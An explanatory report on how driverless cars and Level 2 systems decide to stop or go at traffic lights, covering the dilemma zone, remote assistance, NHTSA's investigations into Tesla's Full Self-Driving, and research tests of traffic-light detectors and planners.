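# Safety and reliability of AI decisions in driverless cars and connected automated parking

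## How a driverless car decides to stop or go, and where it needs a network

A driverless car is a road vehicle that a computer can drive with nobody at the wheel. Cameras and other sensors observe the road, software works out a path many times a second, and motors turn the steering and apply the brakes. Robotaxi companies run such cars commercially in the United States and China. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company, a sister company of Google, had 3,000 cars in February 2026. Together they drove over four million miles and gave over 400,000 rides a week.

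A driverless car must repeatedly decide whether to stop, wait or go. It can hit someone if it goes when it should stop, or block a junction or an ambulance if it stops when it should go. Unlike a human driver, some driverless cars and automated car parks also depend on a network link to a distant person, a data centre or a building.

### Levels of automation

Who is responsible for those decisions depends on the kind of system. The engineering society SAE sets out the usual scale in *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), with six levels from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). At Level 2, the system steers, brakes and accelerates, but the person in the seat is still the driver. SAE calls this partial driving automation and keeps the name "driver assistance" for Level 1, though in everyday use the term covers Level 2 as well. The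 driver "must constantly supervise these support features", according to SAE's chart as printed in Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021).

At Level 3 and above, the system does the whole driving task within set conditions, with no person supervising, and is called an automated driving system. The California Department of Motor Vehicles uses a similar definition in its regulations and adds that it applies whether or not a driver is in the seat.

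Levels 3 and 4 differ in what happens when the system reaches its limits. In an example from the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation*, a Level 3 feature for motorway traffic jams alerts the driver to take over when the traffic clears or a snowstorm begins. A Level 4 system has no driver to alert, so it must bring the car to a minimal risk condition, a stable state that is usually a stop. The robotaxi company Zoox gives the example of an automated pullover. Stopping in a live traffic lane instead would put the vehicles behind at greater risk.

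A system's operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it is meant to work. *Driving Automation Definitions* points out that automation levels describe features, not vehicles, because a feature may be switched off or unavailable. The same car can offer Level 2 on one road and Level 3 on another.

### From sensors to brakes

Engineers have traditionally divided driving software into stages. Perception turns sensor readings into a description of the scene, such as the lanes, a cyclist and a red light. Prediction estimates where other road users will be over the next few seconds. Planning chooses a path and a speed that fit the route, the traffic rules and those predictions. Control converts the path into steering, throttle and brake commands, and corrects for errors as the car moves. The cycle then repeats with new sensor data.

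A driverless car may carry several kinds of sensor but only one, the camera, that can tell red from green. In a survey of the field, *Road Infrastructure Perception for Autonomous Driving*, Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that cameras are the main sensors for reading lights and signs, which are small and convey their meaning through colours and symbols. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and radar mostly provide supporting geometric information.

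A newer design merges most of the stages into one end-to-end neural network, which takes in camera images and outputs a path or a set of control commands. The whole network is trained on recorded driving. It doesn't have to produce an explicit finding that the light is red, so a wrong decision is harder to trace.

In a staged system, a perception error passes straight into planning. A merged system avoids this hand-over but can overlook small objects. In *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving with Modular Traffic Light and Sign Recognition*, Schmidt, Nazar and colleagues (2025) described both problems in driving software built on large language models. As a compromise, they added a separate traffic-light detector to two existing systems and tested them in a simulator. The first system's overall score rose from 40.4 to 46.1. The second's rose from 44.7 to 48.7, but only because it finished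 more of its routes. Its separate score for avoiding collisions and violations fell from 0.90 to 0.88.

### Reading a light: state and relevance

A driverless car has to determine both the state of a traffic signal and its relevance. Signal state is what the light is showing, which can be red, amber, green, flashing or dark. Signal relevance is whether that light governs the car's lane. Even if the camera correctly identifies a green light, the car can still run a red if the green was for the turning lane next to it.

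A passing lorry or a moment of low confidence can change the reading of a traffic light from one frame to the next, so Schmidt and colleagues take a weighted vote over three frames. The newest frame counts three times, the one before it twice and the oldest once. They then multiply each vote by 3 for red, 2 for green or 1 for amber. If two frames show red and the newest shows green, red scores (2 + 1) × 3 = 9 and green scores 3 × 2 = 6, so the system stays with red. A second green frame switches it to green, which delays going by one frame. A single red frame after two greens switches it to red at once, again by 9 to 6.

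The established way to determine which traffic lights apply to a car's lane is to use a high-definition map, a detailed record of lanes and signals that the operator prepares in advance. People link each light on the map to its lanes. The car then works out its own position, calculates where the light should appear in the camera image, and looks there. *TLD-READY* (Polley, Pavlitska and colleagues, 2024) lists two drawbacks of this method. The search area has to be large because the camera calibration, position and map are all slightly inexact, and the method works only on streets that somebody has annotated.

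Polley and colleagues used the arrows painted on the road instead. Their system finds the arrows, picks out those that apply to the car, and matches them to the arrows on the signal heads, with 96% accuracy on one public dataset. It doesn't need a map, but it only works where the road has painted arrows. A cruder rule, to obey the largest and topmost light in view, works without a map or arrows but often picks the wrong light.

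Other drivers' behaviour also provides evidence of which traffic lights apply to which lanes. Monninger, Weber and Staab (2023), in *Semantic Map Learning of Traffic Light to Lane Assignment*, inferred these links from recorded traffic. Their more cautious method starts by assuming that every light at a junction governs every lane. They estimate that drivers run red lights in under 5% of passes, so the method drops a link only if vehicles in that lane passed that light at red too often for red-light running to explain. This starting assumption is safer because a missing link may make the car ignore a red light that applies to it, while a surplus link may make it stop when its own light is green.

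Zou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *One Perception, All Maneuvers*, removed the separate matching step. Their network takes one front-camera image and gives a colour and a permission, stop or go, for each of four manoeuvres: straight on, left, right and U-turn. In their data, a manoeuvre is labelled "none" if no signal could reliably be tied to it, and "none" counts as go. This makes sense for a right turn that has no light of its own, but much less sense when there is a light that is hard to make out. The permission is based only on the signals, so the planner still has to combine it with the lane layout, the route and other traffic.

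A driverless car may have to brake even when a green light certainly applies to it. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) gives the example of a car stuck in the junction after its light has turned red. A car arriving on green should brake for the stuck car if there is room, because right of way is "given, not taken".

### The amber problem

With amber, the right answer depends on speed and distance. The distance a car needs in order to stop is

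stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² / (2 × braking rate)

A car's stopping distance is the distance it covers before the brakes act plus the distance it covers while slowing steadily to zero. At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and gentle braking of 2.5 m/s², these distances are 6.9 m and 38.6 m, so the car needs about 45.5 m to stop. If it holds its speed instead, it covers about 41.7 m during a three-second amber. If the car is 43 m from the stop line when the light turns amber, it can therefore neither stop gently before the line nor reach it before red.

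Traffic engineers call this stretch, just under 4 m long in the example, a dilemma zone. Wei, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA-DZ*, trace the idea to work by Gazis and others in 1960 and note that it has long been associated with red-light running, abrupt braking and rear-end conflicts. The classic definition is stricter than the example because it requires the car to clear the junction during the amber. *VISTA-DZ* also describes a second definition based on behaviour, the stretch in which between 10% and 90% of drivers stop. A driverless car that brakes there may well surprise the human driver behind it, who might have kept going.

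Setting the two distances equal shows that the gap closes if the amber lasts at least the reaction time plus speed / (2 × braking rate), which here is about 3.3 seconds. With a three-second amber, there is no dilemma zone if the car approaches at 45 km/h or less, or if it brakes from 50 km/h at about 2.8 m/s², only slightly harder than the gentle stop. Braking from 50 km/h at 4.5 m/s², the car could stop in about 28 m.

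Harder braking may put the car behind at risk. *A Review on Drivers Red Light Running Behavior Predictions* (2020) links sudden stops at amber to rear-end crashes, which often cause minor injuries such as whiplash. Running the red leads to right-angle crashes, which tend to injure people more severely. Stopping firmly when it should have gone is therefore usually a less harmful mistake for the car than running the red, provided the road is dry enough for hard braking.

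A computer can do this calculation before the light turns amber. *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) gives two conditions for carrying on. The car must be able to reach the junction before red even if the amber comes immediately after the decision, and it must get across before the end of the "all red" phase, the short interval in which every direction has a red light. A car 40 m from a 20 m wide junction needs 4.3 seconds to get across at 50 km/h. A car in the dilemma zone can neither meet both conditions nor stop gently, so the planner has to slow the car earlier or accept harder braking.

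The reaction time in the formula includes the time the software takes to recognise the light. Polley and colleagues cite an estimate that recognition can take at most 100 milliseconds if the car is to brake safely in adverse conditions. At 50 km/h, each tenth of a second adds 1.4 m to the stopping distance.

### False go and false stop

A false go occurs when the car moves although it should stop or stay stopped, and a false stop occurs when it stops or stays stopped although it should move. The two errors are linked because recognition software estimates probabilities. If the software estimates an 80% chance that the light is green, a car that requires 70% certainty will go, while one that requires 95% will stop. Raising the required certainty prevents some false goes but also turns some correct decisions to go into false stops. Reducing both errors at once requires better evidence, such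 as a clearer view, a better model or a second source of information.

Zou and colleagues tested models that made this trade-off in opposite ways. One gave a false go in 1.3% of the cases where the car should have stopped and a false stop in 48.8% of the cases where it should have gone. Another had a false-go rate of 28.1% and a false-stop rate of 2.7%. Like Monninger and colleagues, they treat the false go as the more dangerous error. That is surely right for a single car at a single light, but it is less clear for a fleet whose cars all stop at once.

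Cautious driving does not guarantee safety either, because a system can be too cautious in some situations and not cautious enough in others. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source Level 4 system, in a simulated copy of a University of Michigan test track. It over-reacted to vehicles cutting in ahead of it in 81% of cases, and in 71% it waited several seconds after a pedestrian had left a crosswalk. Yet it hit a person crossing away from a crosswalk in 79% of cases. The test deliberately favoured difficult situations, and Autoware may well lag behind commercial systems, so these are not crash rates to expect on the road.

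### Four uses of a network

Everything described so far can run on computers inside the car. Networks serve four other purposes, and delays matter much more for some than for others.

Delivering maps and software updates is the least urgent use of the network. A car can drive for some time on the versions it already has, although an old map may not show a new traffic signal.

In remote assistance, a distant person answers a query from the car or suggests a path while the car keeps driving itself. In remote driving, a distant person or computer controls the car's motion over the network. SAE added both terms to its standard in 2021, according to the trade magazine ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International. The distinction drew political attention in February 2026, when US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use remote staff.

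Most of the replies that describe the work describe it as assistance rather than remote driving. Aurora (2026), which develops driverless trucks, wrote that its staff cannot steer, brake or accelerate a truck, and that if nobody answers a request, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for its 3,000 cars. They respond to requests rather than watch particular vehicles, and Waymo's letter to Markey said that the software resolves the vast majority of requests before a person replies. Tesla also allows its operators, as a last resort, to take direct control of a car that is stationary or nearly so and drive it at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). Waymo has a tool that prompts a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, but had never used it outside training.

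The low speeds make sense given latency, the delay between sending a message and its taking effect. Waymo reports a median one-way latency of 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 for those abroad. A remote driver would face that delay twice, once for the video to arrive and once for the command to return. At 50 km/h, a car would travel 4.2 m during the round trip to a US centre and 6.9 m during the round trip to one abroad, not counting the driver's reaction time. At 10 mph, it would travel 1.3 m during the US round trip.

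Remote assistance can work despite such delays only if the car rejects outdated or wrong advice. Every company told Senator Markey that its software would. His office replied that an investigation by the federal National Transportation Safety Board into an incident involving a Waymo car casts doubt on this, and that the companies set their own limits for acceptable latency.

The fourth use is receiving messages from roads and buildings. A connected traffic light can send a car information that a camera has to infer. The signal records used in *V2X-RECT* (2025), a system for predicting the paths of road users, list the lane each light governs, its colour and the time remaining, recorded ten times a second. A car that receives the remaining time could slow down early enough to stay out of the dilemma zone.

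Parking uses networks in two ways. In phone-supervised parking, the owner summons the empty car with an app, watches it drive over at low speed and remains responsible for stopping it. In garage-guided parking, a form of automated valet parking, a computer in the building directs the empty car to a space and back. The car may move only while it holds a driving permission, which is a time-limited message from the garage.

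## Red lights and Tesla's Full Self-Driving: the US federal investigation

The US carmaker Tesla sells a driver assistance system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. It responds to traffic lights, but despite its name it is only a Level 2 system, so the driver is supposed to brake if the car starts to run a red light.

On 7 October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, opened an investigation into cases where this safeguard had failed or come close to failing. The opening document, NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), covers an estimated 2,882,566 vehicles, which is every Tesla that has had FSD. The investigation, numbered PE25012, is a preliminary evaluation (PE), the stage before an engineering analysis, which can lead to a recall.

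NHTSA started with 58 incidents, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people and killed nobody. Of these incidents, 44 came from drivers' complaints, 11 from Tesla's own crash reports and three from the media. A standing federal order requires Tesla to report crashes in which a Level 2 system was on within 30 seconds of the impact (Lambert, 2026, *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*). These reports come from the manufacturer, so they are better evidence that FSD was on at the time than drivers' complaints are.

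In the most common incidents, cars entered a junction on red or moved into lanes of oncoming traffic. In a smaller group, cars went straight on from a turn-only lane or turned from a lane meant for going straight. Some incidents belong to more than one group.

Tesla had already recalled FSD once, in February 2023, over its behaviour at junctions. An earlier version, FSD Beta, might go straight on from a turn-only lane, roll through a stop sign or enter a junction on a steady amber light "without due caution" (NHTSA, 2024).

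### Three failures at a red light

In addition to Tesla's crash reports, NHTSA had 18 complaints and one media report about FSD at red lights. These allege that FSD showed the driver the wrong signal state, did not stop fully, or stopped and then moved off while the light was still red. These failures probably have different causes, so one repair may not fix them all.

A Tesla's screen shows the driver what the software has detected, including traffic lights. If the screen shows green when the light is red, the software has probably misread the light, which is a perception error. The driver also loses a useful warning, because the screen suggests that nothing is wrong.

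In an incomplete stop, the car slows for the red light but does not stop fully. The software has presumably detected something that calls for braking. It may have recognised the light too late, planned the stop badly, or changed its classification of the light as the car approached.

Restarting on red is the most puzzling of the three failures. NHTSA had six reports of crashes in which a Tesla entered a junction on red and collided with other vehicles, four of them with injuries. In at least some of these crashes, the car appeared to have stopped completely under FSD first. A car that stops at a red light has most likely detected it, so the fault probably lay in the software's later decision to go.

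This could happen in several ways. The software may have applied a green light to the wrong lane, which is an error of signal relevance. It may have briefly failed to detect the red light and treated that as permission to go. Or it may have treated the light like a stop sign, stopping and then proceeding, or wrongly applied the US rule that usually allows a right turn on red after a full stop. A sharper camera would do little to prevent the last two errors. The car may also have stopped for the vehicle in front without ever detecting the light, in which case the restart would be a perception failure after all.

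NHTSA has not published a finding on which explanation is right, but it has asked for data that could settle the question. In a letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), the agency requested a timeline of every crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation. Each timeline should show what the software perceived, whether that was accurate, whether it conflicted with the map, what movement the software planned, and when the car stopped and set off. If the software registered the light that applied to the car as red when the car set off again, the planner was at fault.

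### Repeated failures in Joppa, Maryland

Several of the incidents happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland. After working with the state's transportation authority and police, NHTSA concluded that the problem "may be repeatable".

Such a cluster is unlikely to arise by chance. If 25 red-light incidents (the 19 complaints and media reports plus the six crashes) were scattered at random over 300,000 junctions with traffic lights, roughly the number in the United States, the chance that at least two would share a junction would be about 0.1%, because 25 incidents form 300 pairs and each pair has a 1 in 300,000 chance of matching. The true chance is higher because some junctions are busier than others and one Tesla owner may pass the same lights every day. Still, something about the junction probably triggered the error, such as the position of the signals, their timing, the lane layout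 or a map error.

A repeatable fault is easier to study than a random one, because engineers can drive the same approach again and see whether a change has worked. NHTSA understands that Tesla has since taken action at this intersection, but does not describe it. If Tesla corrected a map entry for Joppa, other junctions with the same awkward feature could still cause the same error, but if it retrained the software on that kind of layout, the error may be fixed there too.

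### Does the driver have time to intervene?

Tesla says FSD requires "a fully attentive driver", which implies that the driver should catch any mistake the software makes. NHTSA accepts that the driver is responsible, but it is investigating whether some of FSD's actions are too unexpected for a driver to supervise effectively.

The restart shows the difficulty. Suppose a car is waiting with its front at the stop line, and the nearest crossing lane begins 5 m further on. The car sets off at 2 m/s², an ordinary rate, and after a reaction time *t* the driver brakes hard at 6 m/s². The distance it covers is

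distance = ½ × 2 × *t*² + (2*t*)² / (2 × 6) = 4*t*² / 3

To keep the car out of the crossing lane, the driver must notice the movement, check that the light is still red and start braking within about 1.9 seconds.

| Reaction time | Distance travelled before the car stops | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 1.3 m | Stops well short of the crossing lane |
| 1.5 s | 3.0 m | Stops short of the crossing lane |
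| 2.0 s | 5.3 m | Front of the car just inside the lane |
| 2.5 s | 8.3 m | Car blocks the lane |

An alert driver can therefore react in time to an ordinary restart, but one who has glanced at a passenger may not. If the car accelerates faster, at 3 m/s², the limit falls to about 1.5 seconds. The driver may also be least watchful then, because the car has just stopped correctly for the red light.

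A car that fails to brake for a red light at speed is a harder problem. At 50 km/h, the gentle stop from the earlier amber example begins 38.6 m before the line. A driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs 36.9 m. A driver who waits to see whether FSD will brake at the usual point therefore has only 1.7 m, or 0.12 seconds, to realise that it won't. To be safe, the driver has to brake before it is clear that anything is wrong, or rely on a warning, which some complainants said FSD did not give.

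In one complaint on NHTSA's list, a parent reported that their car missed a red light and took a wrong path with their young daughter on board. The parent wrote that reacting "even a second later" would probably have led to a collision. Nobody has verified the account, but a margin of that size is consistent with the calculation.

In August 2026 the motoring journalist Lei Xing posted a video of a Tesla with FSD on approaching a railway crossing at 9 mph (14 km/h) while the warning lights flashed and a train was coming. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much* that the car slowed but did not stop, and Xing braked. At that speed, a driver with the same reaction time and hard braking needs only about 7.4 m to stop. The car was running version 14.3.7, then the newest, so the problem of failing to stop for signals had persisted through many updates. PE25012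 also covers railway crossings.

None of this helps if there is no driver. Tesla put its Cybercab, a robotaxi without a brake pedal or steering wheel, into commercial service in Austin, Texas, in September 2026. The same day, NHTSA opened an inquiry into how Tesla had certified the car, a step that US law leaves to manufacturers (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). The following month, the agency began considering a petition about Tesla's robotaxis (*Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026).

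### From 58 reports to 80, and where the case stands

By 3 December 2025 NHTSA had 80 reports, made up of 62 complaints, 14 crash reports from Tesla and four media reports. That was 38% more than in October, though Electrek (2026) incorrectly gave the increase as 60%. The agency wrote that the reports "may relate to the alleged defect", so they are not 80 confirmed violations. Most of the increase came from complaints, and news of an investigation can prompt owners to complain.

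NHTSA wanted answers from Tesla by 19 January 2026. Tesla replied that its search for likely keywords had returned many records unrelated to traffic violations, and that staff had to check each one by hand. According to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026), 8,313 records remained in mid-January and Tesla could get through about 300 a day, leaving about 28 days' work. Tesla also objected that answering three large requests from the agency at once, partly over the Christmas holidays, was "unduly burdensome".

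NHTSA agreed to move the deadline for most of the answers to 23 February, then granted further extensions question by question. In February it gave Tesla until 9 March to provide vehicle data and video of the incidents. In March it moved the deadline for answers on tests and software changes to 13 April and agreed to limit them to FSD (Supervised), which excludes the older Beta versions. A memo that NHTSA approved on 20 March set a final deadline of 17 April for the crash-by-crash analysis, including Tesla's view on whether an attentive driver could have intervened.

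That memo appears to be the latest document the agency has published in the case. As of early December 2026, there is no sign that NHTSA has closed PE25012, upgraded it or obtained a recall, so it is probably still a preliminary evaluation 14 months after it began. There is no official finding on the cause of the restarts or on the question of driver supervision.

Tesla has said little in public. Bloomberg's *Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' Faces Another Federal Safety Probe* (2025) reported that the company did not immediately respond to a request for comment, though TribLive noted that it issued an FSD update the week the news broke.

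### Cameras in glare, fog and dust

Another federal investigation concerns FSD's performance when its cameras' view is poor. Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, and FSD now relies on cameras alone. Low sun, fog or airborne dust can hide a vehicle ahead, so the software has to detect when the cameras' view has degraded and alert the driver in time. NHTSA calls this degradation detection.

NHTSA opened its case, PE24031, in October 2024 after four crashes, including one in which a Tesla killed a pedestrian, according to Electrek. By March 2026 the case covered nine crashes, one of them fatal and another with an injury. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026) reports that in the crashes the agency reviewed, the software either missed common conditions that impaired the cameras or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed more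 crashes in similar conditions, and in each of these FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla started work on an improved detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash and seven months after the crash happened. Tesla's analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, which is a weaker claim than saying it would have prevented them. The analysis also implies that the update would have made no difference in the other six. In March 2026 the agency still did not know which cars had received the update.

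The count of nine is probably too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling kept it from uniformly identifying all crashes that happened with FSD on, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting.

On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. It now covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, and the agency will examine six more incidents. According to a Bloomberg report carried by Transport Topics, the upgrade could provide the basis for a recall, and Tesla again did not immediately respond.

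In July NHTSA followed up with *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), with replies due on 12 August. The agency asked about a Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of relying on cameras. It also asked why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime. A silent yellow alert is easier to miss, particularly for a driver who is watching the road as instructed.

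In the letter, NHTSA also asks about the trade-off between false go and false stop. It asks what Tesla did to reduce needless braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes made the software miss more real hazards.

Tesla uses a technique it calls direct photon counting to deal with the visibility problem. On an earnings call in April 2025, the company said this eliminates the degradation caused by glare. The agency has asked for a technical description, test results and a list of the cars that use it. Outsiders cannot easily check the claim. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) states that one of Tesla's responses in the case is entirely confidential.

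Bringing back radar might help FSD detect a vehicle in fog, but it would not help it tell a red light from a green one. In both investigations, though, NHTSA doubts that the driver, who is the backup, always learns in time that they need to take over.

### Tesla's safety statistics and the missing denominator

Tesla also defends FSD more broadly with collision statistics. In November 2025 it said on its website that cars travel about five million miles between major collisions with FSD on, compared with about 700,000 miles for the average US driver. In a post on X, it described driving with FSD as "even safer".

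The collision figure for FSD measures the car and its supervising driver together. If the driver intervenes before FSD runs a red light, the software's error does not appear in the figure. The average US driver also has an older car with fewer safety features and drives on all kinds of roads in all weather, whereas Tesla owners choose when to switch FSD on. A fairer test would compare similar Teslas on the same roads, in the same conditions, with and without FSD. That test would show whether supervised FSD is safer than manual driving, but not how often the software runs red lights.

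In another post, Tesla wrote that a person might drive half a million miles in 50 years, that its fleet covers as much every 3.5 minutes, and that FSD can therefore "react safely" to any strange situation. But the fleet's mileage includes manual driving, and recording a situation doesn't mean that FSD can handle it well. NHTSA listed both posts among 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asked whether each statement was accurate and whether it implied more automation than the system has. In another of the 15, a driver asked about texting with FSD on, and Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes".

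Eighty complaints among 2.88 million vehicles is one for every 36,000, but this ratio does not measure the risk of using FSD, because many of those cars may rarely use it. If owners had driven a billion miles with FSD on, there would be one complaint for every 12.5 million miles. At ten billion miles, there would be one for every 125 million. The number of incidents is also uncertain, since a driver who brakes in time has little reason to report it to the government. The complaints can show that a failure exists and, as in Joppa, that it recurs, but their number cannot show whether FSD runs red lights more often than people do, or whether it was getting better or worse between October and December 2025.

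NHTSA has asked Tesla for the mileage data needed to calculate a crash rate. In its December 2025 letter, the agency requested the miles driven with FSD on and off, and in its July 2026 letter, it requested monthly mileage for each driving mode. The crash count might still be incomplete. According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), the agency had opened an audit of Tesla's crash reporting by October 2025 because numerous reports had arrived several months or more after the crashes.

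Missing details also make individual crashes hard to interpret. In July 2025, a Tesla failed to stop at a stop sign in Buena Vista Township, New Jersey, according to police, and killed Stephen Field, the 82-year-old driver of another car. More than a year later, Lambert matched the crash to a federal record in which Tesla had marked its driver assistance as "Verified Engaged" but redacted key fields, so the public cannot tell whether the car was using FSD or Autopilot, Tesla's simpler system. In November 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported three more deadly crashes of this kind, again from redacted records.

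A driving system can be on during a crash without having caused it. In June 2026, a Tesla crashed into a house in Texas and killed a grandmother. The following month, the Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026) reported that, according to federal investigators, the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down.

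## Experiments that test how traffic-light recognition fails

Crash reports and complaints show some of the red lights that cars got wrong, but not how many they got right. Researchers can measure how often recognition software is right by testing it on pictures of traffic lights whose state they already know. They can also alter the pictures to find out what causes errors, or feed errors into driving software to see how the planned path changes.

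The studies below test research models and publicly available software, not the systems that Tesla or Waymo run on the road. The error rates in these studies are therefore a poor guide to commercial cars, but the same kinds of error may well occur in those cars too.

### Altering pictures of traffic lights

To test a detector, someone normally has to label every picture by hand. Metamorphic testing avoids most of this work. The tester alters a picture in a known way and checks whether the detector responds as it should. Adding artificial rain to a photo of a red light should not change the detector's answer, because the light is still red and in the same place. Turning the red light green should change the answer from red to green.

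If *m* is the detector, *i* the original picture and *τ* the alteration, the two rules are

weather and camera effects: *m*(*τ*(*i*)) = *m*(*i*)

changes to the lights themselves: *m*(*τ*(*i*)) = *τ*(*m*(*i*))

If a pair of answers breaks its rule, the detector got at least one of the two pictures wrong.

In *TigAug*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a tool that applies these rules with 12 alterations. Four imitate weather and glare (rain, snow, fog and lens flare), and three imitate camera problems (overexposure, underexposure and motion blur). The other five change the lights by swapping red and green, moving them, adding more, turning them sideways or shrinking them.

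The team trained four widely used detectors, YOLOv5, YOLOX, Faster R-CNN and SSD, on two public collections of street pictures, which together contain 46,565 pictures and 133,717 labelled lights. They kept a sixth of the pictures for testing. They scored the detectors by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high when a detector finds the lights, draws a tight box around each one, classifies its state correctly and reports few lights that aren't there.

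The scores fell by an average of 39.8% on the altered pictures. YOLOv5, one of the two best detectors, dropped from 0.615 to 0.422 on the Californian collection, and Faster R-CNN from 0.459 to 0.212. Turning the lights sideways lowered scores the most, by 63.9%, probably because the detectors had seen few horizontal signals in training. Motion blur lowered them by 63.5% and fog by 50.3%. Shrinking the lights lowered them by only 17.1%, but the change was mild. In a picture 1,280 pixels wide, it would make a light look about 25% farther away.

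The detectors missed lights, reported the wrong state or mistook a car's rear light for a traffic light. Lu and colleagues cite a similar case from the road, in which Tesla's Autopilot mistook the moon for an amber light and slowed down while travelling at highway speed.

A badly placed box lowers the score even if the colour is right, so a 39.8% lower score does not mean that the detectors misread 39.8% of the lights. The score also does not distinguish a red light read as green, which could cause a false go, from a green light read as red, which could cause a false stop.

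Student reviewers judged 27.9% of the altered pictures unnatural. In many of the rejected snow and fog pictures, even a person could not see the lights. It is hard to count those misses as detector errors, although a car in thick fog would still have to cope with a light it cannot detect.

The team then retrained the detectors with some altered pictures mixed in. Scores on altered test pictures rose by 67.5% on average, while scores on the original pictures stayed about the same. A YOLOv5 detector retrained on all 12 alterations scored 0.608 on altered pictures, almost matching its score on unaltered pictures before retraining. Retraining on all 12 took 36 hours on average, which is little compared with the work of collecting and labelling pictures in every kind of weather. However, the test used the same artificial effects as the retraining, so the gain in real fog or rain, which the study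 did not measure, could be smaller.

### Confusing red with green, and missing amber

The share of lights for which software confuses red and green is more useful for judging safety. Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured it in *AnchorReasoning* for eight vision-language models, which take in pictures and text. In this study, the models produced a description of the scene and a path for the car. The team trained them on about 416,000 frames of unusual and difficult driving from a public Waymo dataset. After training, the models confused red and green for 1.3% to 4.4% of the lights.

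The models were handicapped by having no earlier pictures and no map. Each received only a single wide picture from three forward-facing cameras, the car's recent motion and a route instruction. The test also used only 456 frames, and the dataset averages about one marked object of any kind per frame, so the lowest rates are probably based on only a few lights. Those rates are too uncertain to rank the eight models.

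Amber lights are harder to classify than red or green ones. To label the training data cheaply, Bao and colleagues wrote a simple rule that classifies a light by the colour of its brightest pixels. Its labels matched human labels for 97.8% of 11,318 lights, and it confused red and green in only 0.4% to 1.3% of cases. But it correctly classified only 42% of the amber lights in one batch and 59% in another.

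When the team loosened the definition of amber, the rule found 87% of the amber lights in the first batch, but it also labelled so many red lights amber that only 6% of its amber labels were correct. People eventually labelled the amber lights by hand. The high overall agreement had hidden the problem because amber lights are rare in the data. Those few frames matter because they determine whether a car approaching a junction begins to brake in time.

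### How recognition errors change the planned path

A recognition error matters only if it changes what the car does. In *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this effect in end-to-end planners, the merged networks that turn camera images into a path. Developers usually train these networks to notice vehicles, pedestrians and the shape of the road, but pay less attention to lights and signs.

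The team gave six planners an extra training task: reporting the type and position of each traffic light and sign. In some versions, the planner also received a short text stating which lights and signs govern the car's lane. One benchmark was closed-loop, meaning that a simulator carried out the planner's decisions and the surroundings responded. In that benchmark, a planner called VAD improved its driving score from 42.3 to 56.4 out of 100 and completed 21.3% of its routes without an infraction, up from 15%. It also drove more slowly relative to other traffic.

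Zhang and colleagues tested whether a planner needs this training or whether a simple rule about red lights would do. They tried two rules on nuScenes, a set of recordings of real city driving. The first made VAD stop for any red light within 30 metres, and the second only for red lights that govern its own lane. The table compares the planned path with the one the human driver took.

| Version of VAD | Gap from the human's path at 3 seconds | Collision rate at 3 seconds |
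|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.05 m | 0.41% |
| Stop for any red light within 30 m | 1.43 m | 0.76% |
| Stop only for this lane's red lights | 1.07 m | 0.35% |
| Trained on lights, signs and lanes | 0.92 m | 0.26% |

Stopping for every red light made the planner worse, because many of the lights belonged to other lanes. Checking whether each light applied to the car's lane removed nearly all of that harm, but the path was still no closer to the human driver's than the original planner's had been. The trained version did best on both measures.

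The collision figures come from recordings in which other vehicles do not react, so a car that stops needlessly may be "hit" by a recorded vehicle that would have braked in reality. The difference between 0.35% and 0.26% is also small, at about five frames if the rates are shares of the 6,019 validation frames. Neither measure counts how often the planner ran a red light.

The team also tested another planner, on a different benchmark, by randomly removing detected lights and signs, inserting false ones, or adding errors to their estimated distances. Before any errors were introduced, the planner scored 28.9, compared with 25.1 for the same planner without the extra training. As the errors grew, the score fell gradually but stayed above 25.1 in all three tests.

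That is encouraging, but the team reports only the overall score for these tests, which does not show that missed lights are harmless. The score combines obedience to lights with collisions, staying on the road, progress, comfort and other factors. In the harder of the benchmark's two stages, the planner already obeyed the lights in 98.0% of cases before the extra training and 98.9% after it, so most of the improvement in the score came from other factors. If injected errors had cut obedience from 98.9% to 94%, there would have been more than five times as many violations. If those were spread evenly, the overall score would have fallen only to about 27.5, still well above 25.1.

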